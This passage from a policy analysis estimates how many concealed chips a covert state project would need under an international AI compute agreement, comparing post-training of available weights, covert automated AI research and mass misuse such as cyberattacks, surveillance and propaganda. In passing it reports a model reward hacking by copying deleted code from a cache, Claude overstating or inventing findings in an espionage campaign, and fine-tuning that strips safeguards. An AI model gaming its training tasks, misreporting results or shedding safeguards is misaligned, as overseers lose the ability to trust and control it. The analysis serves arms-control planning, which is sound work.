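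The following table converts these examples to a common unit, counting a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e. The last row is hypothetical. It applies Cursor's ratio to DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 2.7 million chip-hours, based on Khatri and colleagues' percentage.

| Post-training job | H100e-hours | H100e for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning pass over DeepSeek-R1's examples | 800–1,800 | less than 1 |
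| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 | 34 |
| Longest run by Khatri and colleagues | 250,000 | 58 |
| Their whole study | 1 million | 230 |
| Cursor's ratio applied to DeepSeek-V3 | 15 million | 3,500 |

The last figure is rough because Cursor doesn't explain how it measures compute. Still, the range is enormous, and its top end will probably rise as developers apply heavy reinforcement learning to larger base models. If someone used as much compute for post-training as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, the post-training standard would require as many chips as the pretraining standard.

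### How good the available weights are

The argument for this standard assumes that a covert project can start from a strong model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows that it can. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI capabilities to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

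The best open model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Moonshot released its weights on November 4, it matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 this lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions, compared with only 4 to 6 months on those with public questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached a given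 score earlier with unreleased models.

Even a lag of ten months would matter little to an agreement meant to last for decades. Everyone would already have that year's open models when the agreement took effect. Governments could stop further releases, but Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

A state could close the remaining gap by stealing model weights, and inspectors would not detect the theft by counting chips. The cautious assumption is that a capable state already has the weights of the best closed model. This would give the state only a limited advantage, since an open model of nearly the same quality usually appears within months. Theft would matter much more if a developer had a far stronger unreleased model when the agreement began.

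A state can also get some of a closed model's ability without its weights through distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes its own model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The technique works when a developer uses it on its own models: Guo and colleagues trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and these reasoned better than the ordinary versions. The fine-tuning takes little compute, as the estimate of 10^21 FLOP for DeepSeek's examples suggests. Producing the answers is the compute-intensive step, and it happens on the chips of the stronger model's owner, which inspectors would have counted and approved. Distillation therefore reduces the number of hidden chips a covert project needs, although it mostly helps a weaker model approach the stronger one and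 does little to help it go further.

### How far post-training can take a fixed model

OpenAI's recent models are the most striking evidence that post-training can greatly improve a model. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all of its progress came from post-training. If that is right, a state that had stolen GPT-4o's weights in 2024 would already have had the base model for a 2025 frontier model, but not OpenAI's methods and training tasks.

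But post-training improves some abilities more than others. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same base, scored 39.2%. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%, and on a Chinese counterpart R1 did slightly worse than V3. Guo and colleagues interpret their results as showing that pretrained models already have a great deal of untapped potential. A covert project should therefore find it easier to improve a model's reasoning than to add specialist knowledge that its pretraining left out.

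The quality of the base also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. When Khatri and colleagues trained a larger model alongside their small one, it surpassed the small model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, likewise writes that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning at Cursor. The ceiling for a given base can be raised somewhat, and Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing one step of the calculation more precisely. Even so, Cursor, which had gone further than most with someone else's weights, decided to train its next model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

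DeepSeek's jump on the AIME also exaggerates what a covert project could gain now, because R1-Zero started from a base model that had had no reinforcement learning, whereas recent open models have already had a lot of it. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a better guide. Cursor spent heavily on improving an open model at one kind of work, and the result ranked third on an independent index of programming agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This is impressive for a company that hadn't pretrained the model, but it did not put Cursor ahead of the frontier.

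Post-training on available weights therefore looks like a fairly reliable way to approach the frontier and become very good at particular tasks. There is much less evidence that it can take a covert project well past the frontier, unless the project also has better training methods than everyone else. A negotiator worried about a state secretly building superintelligence has less reason to adopt this standard than one worried about a state making an existing model much better at, say, attacking computer networks.

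Besides chips, such a project would need good tasks and reliable ways to score the answers. Cursor had to keep producing harder tasks because its model began to solve most of the ones it had. The model also learned to cheat, in one case by recovering a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file instead of writing the code itself. A state short of either good tasks or reliable scoring would get much less out of its hidden chips, even if it had enough of them.

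### Whether a tolerance this small would work

A tolerance at the bottom of the range is useless. Retraining a model to drop its safeguards takes only fine-tuning, so the significant quantity would be a handful of chips at most. Even the 34 H100e needed to post-train DeepSeek-R1 would fit in five ordinary servers, and inspectors can't expect to find every cluster of that size. The roughly 300,000 chips that Plan A expects to remain untraced could repeat that post-training more than 8,000 times in 180 days.

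Post-training is also easier to divide among hidden sites than pretraining. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a recent shift towards training many specialist models and merging them into one. Each specialist could be a separate job on its own small cluster. Reinforcement learning can be split further, because some chips produce attempts while others update the weights. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let the updates run up to eight steps ahead of the attempts. Their chips were in one cluster, and sending new weights between distant sites would be slower, but the method evidently doesn't need all the chips to be synchronized.

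The upper end of the range is more useful. Post-training on the scale of the table's last row would use about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 170 times the draft's limit. It would take 3,500 H100e for 180 days, about an eighteenth of the 64,000 H100e needed for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. An agreement that adopted the post-training standard would do best to base its tolerance on post-training on this scale and accept that chip counting can't prevent post-training that uses less compute. The figure of 3,500 is for a base model as small as DeepSeek-V3, and post-training a larger model to the same degree would take more chips.

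Negotiators would then have to decide whether a few thousand missing chips are more dangerous when used to train a model or to run one. A state with weights as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro's could skip further training and use its hidden chips to run many copies of the model as AI researchers.

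## The case for covert automated AI research as the standard

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors. If they could do nearly all of it, a covert project would no longer need hundreds of scientists, who are hard to recruit in secret. It could use copies of a model as its research staff, train a better model using their discoveries, and have that model do the next round of research. People who consider this the most dangerous use of hidden chips fear an intelligence explosion, in which each round is faster than the last. It could end in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A state that went through an intelligence explosion alone would have AI that no other country could match and that it might not be able to control, whereas secretly repeating GPT-6 Astra's training run would only let it catch up with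 an existing model.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research. The American think tank IFP examined their case and found the risks plausible but hard to measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. If jumps in ability like that happened every week or every day, according to IFP, developers might be unable to monitor each new model properly, and nobody else would have time to prepare defences.

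If the agreement exists to prevent covert automated AI research, the tolerance should be low enough that a covert project couldn't complete an intelligence explosion while the agreement lasts. How low that is depends mostly on whether AI researchers can make progress without many chips for experiments.

### What the research would use chips for

A secret research programme would need chips to run its AI researchers, to test their ideas, and to train the final model.

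Automated AI researchers need few chips to run. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, needs 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If an H100 does 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, it produces about 1,350 tokens a second. That is enough for 27 AI researchers, each thinking and writing at 50 tokens a second. A thousand H100e would run 27,000 of them, far more than the research staff of any AI company, or 2,700 if the model were ten times larger. Long documents and memory limits would reduce these numbers, but probably not enough to make researchers the scarce resource.

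Testing ideas takes many more chips. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train models with and without it, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. An estimated 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. It is less clear how developers split this share between experiments and running AI researchers, and the split must be changing as AI does more of the work.

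A final training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's takes 64,000 H100e for 180 days. If a covert project divided its compute as OpenAI did, the whole programme, including experiments, would take ten times as much, or 640,000 H100e for 180 days. A project that aims to pass the frontier has to run experiments that a follower could skip.

Companies also use chips to serve customers, which a covert project doesn't need to do. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their computing for customers and 20% for research. A covert project could use all of its computing for research, so comparing its chips with the world's total stock overstates its disadvantage.

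### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario in which the AI Futures Project sets out Plan A, gives the most detailed estimate of how fast such a project could go. In one branch, China hides about 500,000 H100e from the inspectors. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly half of it used for AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the world's research computing.

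The agreement's pause takes effect in early 2030. One reader worked out from the scenario that the covert project would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports that Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate more than a decade. They think this leaves enough time, because they want the agreement to have achieved its purpose by about 2040.

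The 500,000 figure is well below the group's median estimate of how much compute China could divert, which is 1.5 million H100e according to a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. An author confirmed there that the 1.5 million estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project.

The group's published model of AI research helps to explain why the group expects the project to be slow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes AI progress in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire programming staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human scientist in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, such systems improve themselves without human help. The model treats experiment compute as a separate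 input in every stage. Once programming takes almost no human labor, better AI programmers add less and less, because they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Further acceleration then has to come mainly from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

A much simpler formula gives a feel for the numbers:

years needed = G × (C ÷ H)^α

Here G is the number of years the frontier would have needed to reach superintelligence if the race had continued, C is the frontier's research compute, and H is the hidden compute. The exponent α measures how much having fewer chips slows research. A project with a two-hundredth of the frontier's chips would work at a two-hundredth of its speed if α were 1, and at the same speed if α were 0.

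In the branch of the scenario where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in 2031, so G is about one year. With C at 100 million H100e, the formula gives these times in years:

| Hidden chips (H100e) | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16 | 32 | 63 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| 1.5 million | 5 | 8 | 12 |

An α of about 0.5 reproduces the scenario's 14 years. This is a moderate assumption, since it means that a project with a hundredth of the chips still works at a tenth of the speed. But the result is quite sensitive to both α and C. The 100 million H100e belong to several competing companies, which duplicate much of each other's work. If the leading company had a quarter of them and could have reached superintelligence in a year on its own, the covert project's handicap would be 50 instead of 200, and it would take seven years instead of 14. If the project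 also had 1.5 million hidden chips in total, it would take about four years.

Chip wear might help the inspectors. One reader of the scenario pointed out that most GPUs seem to break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't buy replacements. A project planned for 14 years would have to hide spares or start with many more chips than it would use at once.

### The dispute over ten years for one year's work

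The reader who worked out the dates found them baffling. If the frontier was a year from superintelligence when the pause began, the covert project seemingly had little progress left to make, and it could draw on the AI research that Plan A requires companies to publish. The reader also doubted that China would sign an agreement that left its models a year behind America's.

One of the scenario's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have far less of it than a normal developer, but accepted that published algorithms would help the project. Limiting this help is one of the main reasons Plan A lets the permitted models improve mostly through larger training runs and tries to hold back algorithmic progress. A covert project can use a better algorithm the same day it is published, but gains nothing from another developer's larger data centre.

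The first half of this reply is persuasive as long as α isn't close to zero. The second half depends on regulators being able to choose what kind of progress companies make. The scenario proposes that regulators steer companies away from advances that spread easily, such as a new model architecture, and towards those that don't, such as a huge library of training tasks or a method that only works at large scale. Another reader thought this would slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. In that reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model subtly smarter, and rivals copy it before the American regulator has finished asking questions. Publication was also supposed to weaken the incentive to look for better algorithms, because a company couldn't keep them to itself. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has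 since conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation.

The leak could shorten the project from 14 years to seven if published research supplied half of the progress needed. A single large discovery would be worse. One reader, who cited the researcher Steven Byrnes as sharing the worry, argued that the research community will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Any tolerance based on today's methods would then be too high. Another reader disagreed, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small laboratories are unlikely to find such an algorithm.

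Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem either. The first of these two readers proposed placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories and keeping dangerous findings from everyone else. But as another commenter objected, these two governments are the most capable of running a covert project, and both would know the algorithm.

The AI Futures Project is not very sure of its answer. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and still have substantial uncertainty. The reviewer who wrote *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the plan, but became more nervous about this part because the argument depends on plausible guesses about how much compute a covert project would need.

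### Whether a lack of chips can stop an intelligence explosion

This dispute stems from a more general one about whether AI can improve itself rapidly without more hardware. Researchers call such improvement a software intelligence explosion. If it is possible, it could also happen in a covert project with a fixed number of chips.

Whether the explosion happens depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Suppose each doubling of capability makes the researchers m times as productive and the next doubling k times as hard. Each doubling then takes k/m times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if m is larger than k, but slows until the explosion dies out if k is larger.

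Estimates of m and k are uncertain because nobody has yet observed fully automated research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought rely mainly on past trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a better guide. Its simulations range from superintelligence within months of full automation to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more compute arrives.

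Some models rule out a software explosion by assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute. They measure capability by the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude under their assumption that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. On this view, a covert project that can't add chips would struggle to sustain exponential progress. But their model assumes that a software explosion is impossible, so its fit with past data is weak evidence against one. Compute and capability rose together in those years, so it is hard to tell what would happen if only the number of AI researchers rose.

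A software explosion wouldn't cancel the covert project's handicap, though. Suppose k/m is one half and the frontier's first doubling would take six months. The next would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and the whole series would finish within a year. A project working at a fourteenth of this speed would accelerate in the same way, but its first doubling would take seven years, its second three and a half, and the whole series 14.

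The project takes ten and a half years to achieve its first two doublings, and nearly everything alarming happens in the remaining three and a half. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the covert project similarly takes more than a decade to match top experts, then roughly another year to reach superintelligence. Inspectors who judged a hidden site by what its models could do would therefore probably underestimate it for most of the time it operated.

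The handicap might also shrink over time. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecaster Eli Lifland notes that developers with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less compute, and he shortened his forecast partly for this reason. A project with 27,000 AI researchers for every thousand chips would have an even stronger reason to do this. It could spend more effort on theory, on reading everyone else's results and on choosing its experiments carefully. Today's developers have never needed to economise on chips to that extent, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to how much this would help, and an α measured from it might be too high for a covert project.

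People who think chips are the bottleneck also have to worry about permitted chips. Davidson criticises Plan A for adding what he calls dry tinder, meaning large amounts of compute that only rules keep away from dangerous research. If a lack of compute would have prevented a software explosion, a decade of building data centres would remove that protection. If the agreement then collapsed, the explosion would happen on chips that inspectors had counted and approved. Kokotajlo shares the concern. He thinks a renewed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as one without the agreement, and he wants the data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if it breaks down.

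### What AI has done for AI research so far

According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation of AI research by 2028, and METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of the research tasks by 2032. IFP cites a doubling time of about seven months for METR's time horizon, but by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks.

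There is less evidence about research taste, but it supports the same conclusion. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days proposing and testing hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. Two people are a very small comparison group, and a problem that fits into a week may not need large experiments. But a covert project would look for short problems that need only small experiments.

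Better AI researchers don't necessarily produce faster overall progress, and the evidence on this is mixed. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the speed-up probably came mostly from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on what it had seen from current ones.

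Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. Six weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no acceleration across the industry as of August, according to IFP.

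The two companies' results may be compatible. METR looked at well-specified tasks, where AI tends to improve fastest, and Google DeepMind used a broader index. Anthropic may also have automated more of its research. Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon fits the view that compute drives progress. But METR's finding suggests that AI labour can already speed up research considerably at a company with plenty of chips.

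Neither result provides much evidence about a project with few chips. If AI labour doubled Anthropic's speed only because the company had enough hardware to test all the extra ideas, a covert project would gain less from the same AI researchers. A better test would give a team the best available models and a two-hundredth of the usual compute, then measure how much of the frontier's progress it could match. This would narrow the range for α and be fairly cheap for a company that already has the chips.

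### How close AI was when the agreement began

The formula can also be turned round to give a tolerance. If the agreement has to delay a covert project by D years, the most chips it can afford to lose is:

H = C ÷ (D ÷ G)^(1/α)

With 100 million H100e doing research and a required delay of ten years, the results are:

| Time to superintelligence if the race had continued | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 |
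|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000 | 60,000 | 210,000 |
| 1 year | 320,000 | 1 million | 2.2 million |
| 3 years | 4.9 million | 9 million | 13 million |

If α is 0.5, the number of chips that an agreement can safely lose rises more than a hundredfold from the first row to the last, and halving the remaining time cuts that number to a quarter. The timing of the agreement therefore matters more than any plausible disagreement about α. If AI assistance doubled the pace of the whole field, as METR thinks it roughly did for one kind of task at Anthropic, the tolerance would also fall to a quarter, even if the models themselves had not improved.

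The required delay also has a large effect. If hidden chips last only five years and the project can't replace them, the agreement needs a delay of about five years, and the figures for α = 0.5 rise fourfold. Negotiators shouldn't count on this, because a careful project could keep going longer by running its chips gently or holding some in reserve.

The AI Futures Project agrees that timing matters. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one of its members writes that things look very good if the agreement starts a year before the automated coder, as it does in the scenario, and better still if it starts significantly earlier. Covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts at that milestone or later. By then, a state that had stolen the best weights would have automated expert programmers from the first day, and might be close to superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland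 estimated a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

The milestone also seems to be getting closer. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, according to an AI Futures Project forecast update. This horizon is for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter test than METR's usual 50%. By July, his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If he is right, an agreement that took a few years to negotiate could easily start after his own group would consider it much less safe.

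Negotiators could not copy Plan A's figure of 500,000 H100e into an agreement today, because the table assumes the larger stock of chips that the scenario expects in 2029. Epoch AI was trying to trace about 20 million chips in 2026. If those amounted to 20 million H100e and half of them did research, every figure in the table would fall by a factor of ten. Hiding 500,000 H100e would then give a covert project a twentieth of the frontier's research compute, and the project would need about four and a half years to do a year of frontier work, instead of 14.

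With the smaller stock and superintelligence a year away, the formula gives a tolerance of 32,000 to 220,000 H100e. This range includes the 64,000 needed to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in 180 days, so the research and pretraining standards would give roughly similar limits. With only three months left, the tolerance would fall to between 1,000 and 21,000 H100e. That is closer to the 3,500 chips needed for heavy post-training, so negotiators who feared secret AI research would need a limit almost as strict as the one needed to prevent the retraining of stolen models.

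## The case for large-scale inference for misuse as the standard

A covert project could do harm with existing AI models. Governments and criminals already use them to break into computer networks, watch dissidents and write propaganda. A state with hidden chips could do the same in secret, and the number of chips would limit how many copies of a model it could run at once. Negotiators who fear this most would base the tolerance on how many copies it would take to do serious damage.

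This reasoning suits harms that grow with output. If one copy of a model can attack one company at a time, a thousand copies can attack a thousand. Mass surveillance is perhaps the clearest case. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) points out that authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to spy on their citizens. In East Germany, one percent of the population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time staff. AI could replace these people with a bureaucracy that is loyal to whoever trains or prompts the model and whose size depends on the number of chips.

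Other harms may need only a little output. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs good answers to a limited number of questions, and a thousand more copies of the model giving the same answers would add little. For harms like this, the number of chips barely matters once there are enough to run the model.

### How many agents a chip can run

Much of the large-scale misuse so far has involved agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, at 2 FLOP per active parameter. At 20% utilisation, 1,000 H100e do 4 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second. They can therefore produce 2 million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each.

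The real number is usually lower because chips can't get data from their memory fast enough. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must move the weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters and 500 GB of weights. Serving many users together helps a lot, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for every user. But each user has a separate cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chips must read again for every new token. The cache takes up about 0.3 GB for a text of 8,500 tokens and about 4 GB for 128,000 tokens. Agents keep adding files and tool results to their text, so their caches get large and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

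Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate together, using a calculation calibrated against 111 real test runs. These Blackwell chips are each worth about 2.5 H100e. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. The figure falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000. These estimates are for Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters. A model with 100 billion would generate roughly a third as many tokens.

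An earlier estimate was closer to the simple formula. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 480,000 H100e, or 10^25 FLOP a day, which implies about 12% utilisation. But the estimate starts from arithmetic speed, so it doesn't include the slowdown from long texts.

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) provides a more direct check. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of programming agents to find how many a chip can run at once at an acceptable speed. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has better memory. The true gap is probably smaller, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. The agents also ran at a minimum of only 20 or 30 tokens a second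 (the two companies give different figures), so these results are somewhat better than they would be at a target of 50.

| Basis | Agents on 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| Formula at 20% utilisation | 40,000 |
| OpenAI's estimated capacity, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token | 24,000 |
| GB300 in the agent benchmark | 23,000 |
| Blackwell chips, 8,000 tokens of input | 15,000 |
| Blackwell chips, 25,000 tokens of input | 4,500 |
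| H200 in the agent benchmark | 1,400 |
| Blackwell chips, 128,000 tokens of input | 380 |

The GB300 result is much better than Epoch AI's figure for inputs of similar length. One likely reason is that the benchmark lets chips reuse the cache from an agent's earlier steps, whereas Epoch AI assumes the model processes every request from scratch.

The table also shows that an H100e is a poor unit for this purpose, because it measures arithmetic speed but not memory. According to IFP, Nvidia's H20, designed for sale to China, is slow at training but about 20% faster than an H100 at inference. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 1,000 missing H20s would count as only 150 H100e, even though they could do as much inference as 1,200 H100s. IFP wanted American export controls to take memory bandwidth into account, and an agreement meant to limit misuse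 would need to do the same.

For long tasks on a mixture of chips, 250 tokens a second per H100e is a reasonable planning value. It corresponds to five agents, an eighth of what the formula gives. The value could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

### Cyberattacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model, Claude, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group broke into a handful of the targets. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and, at the peak, performed several operations per second.

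Anthropic doesn't say how much compute the campaign used, but it can't have needed many chips. If the campaign peaked at ten operations a second and each took 500 tokens (both numbers are guesses), 20 H100e would have been enough.

The supply of human operators may have been a tighter limit than the supply of chips. In one example from Anthropic's account, Claude worked for one to four hours on a task that took two to ten minutes of a human operator's time. At that ratio one operator can supervise about 25 agents, so the 5,000 agents on 1,000 H100e would need 200 operators working at once. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. This constraint has since loosened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes operations that ran for hours or days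 with very little supervision. In one case a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and gained access to at least 14.

Tests on simulated networks give a better idea of the cost. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has models attempt a 32-step attack on an imitation company network. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), citing AISI's paper for the cost, reports that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 used up to 100 million tokens, completed 22 steps in about ten hours and cost about $80. In AISI's tests, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts by May 2026.

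A state with hidden chips can run Kimi K3, whose weights are public, even if it can't get Mythos. NIST, the American standards agency, gave Kimi K3 the same test. The model finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts and got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

At 250 tokens a second, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens takes 111 chip-hours. Its $80 price implies only 40 chip-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour, probably because most of the tokens are input, which takes less compute to process. A state that wanted to make ten attempts on each of 10,000 networks over 180 days would therefore need roughly 900 to 2,600 H100e. If every attempt had Kimi K3's one-in-ten chance of success, the state would break into about 6,500 of the networks.

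That last number is surely too high for real networks. One success in ten attempts is very weak evidence, and the test begins when the attacker already has access to the network. AISI also notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether even Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Still, many small organisations have weak defences, and an attacker with spare chips loses little by trying all of them.

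More computation also improves each attack, though with diminishing returns. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, with no plateau observed. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI found that about 8% of a wider set of cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Since each further gain takes ten times as many tokens as the last, a state would usually get more out of extra chips by attacking more targets than by using more computation on each one.

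### When a single discovery is enough

A cyberattack can also depend on one good idea. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, Mythos Preview effectively halved its key strength in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and spared its future users a weak standard. But an attacker who found a similar flaw in a scheme that banks already relied on could do damage, and would need to find it only once.

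In the same project, Mythos Preview also improved the best known attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, again for about $100,000. That work took a billion output tokens. If the HAWK attack took as many, 19 H100e could have produced them in 60 hours at the planning rate. Mythos Preview may well be much larger than the planning rate assumes, which would raise the number of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $100,000 would rent 830 H100e for 60 hours. This is an upper estimate, because Anthropic's price presumably includes a profit.

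Even 830 chips running for two and a half days provide only 50,000 chip-hours, about one three-hundredth of the 15 million it would take to post-train DeepSeek-V3 as heavily as Cursor trained its programming model.

A little output could matter most in biological research. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes a customer of an unauthorised reseller who had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour. Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm, and the same work could serve medicine. But one agent writes 180,000 tokens in an hour, which one H100e could produce in 12 minutes at the planning rate.

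The memory needed to hold the model sets the minimum hardware for such work. The 500 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 would fill more than six H100s, so a standard server with eight is about the smallest practical set-up. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep two such servers outside monitored facilities.

### Surveillance and propaganda

Real surveillance operations show how much staff AI can replace. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards.

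If a model with 100 billion active parameters read 2,000 tokens of messages and call transcripts per SIM card per day, the Malian system would need about 290 H100e. A model reads text faster than it writes it because it can process many input tokens at once, so the simple formula's rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip is realistic here.

Video takes far more compute. If a model looks at one frame a second from each camera and each frame takes 250 tokens, a million cameras would need 125,000 H100e. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, puts the price of AI video analysis at roughly 10 cents an hour, which at $2 per chip-hour implies 50,000 H100e for the same number of cameras. Replacing informants like East Germany's with AI agents would take a similar amount of compute. A country of 80 million people with one agent per hundred inhabitants, all working around the clock, would need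 160,000 H100e.

Propaganda needs little compute. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. One eight-chip server could write them all in two hours, at 1,500 tokens per article. Hardly anyone seems to have read them, and Anthropic found the same of most influence operations it uncovered, so more chips wouldn't have helped. Individual conversations might work better. Holding one a day with each of 10 million people, at 2,000 tokens per person, would take about 930 H100e.

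### From eight chips to hundreds of thousands

| Activity | H100e |
|---|---|
| Advice on a biological project | 8 |
| 8,913 propaganda articles | 8, for 2 hours |
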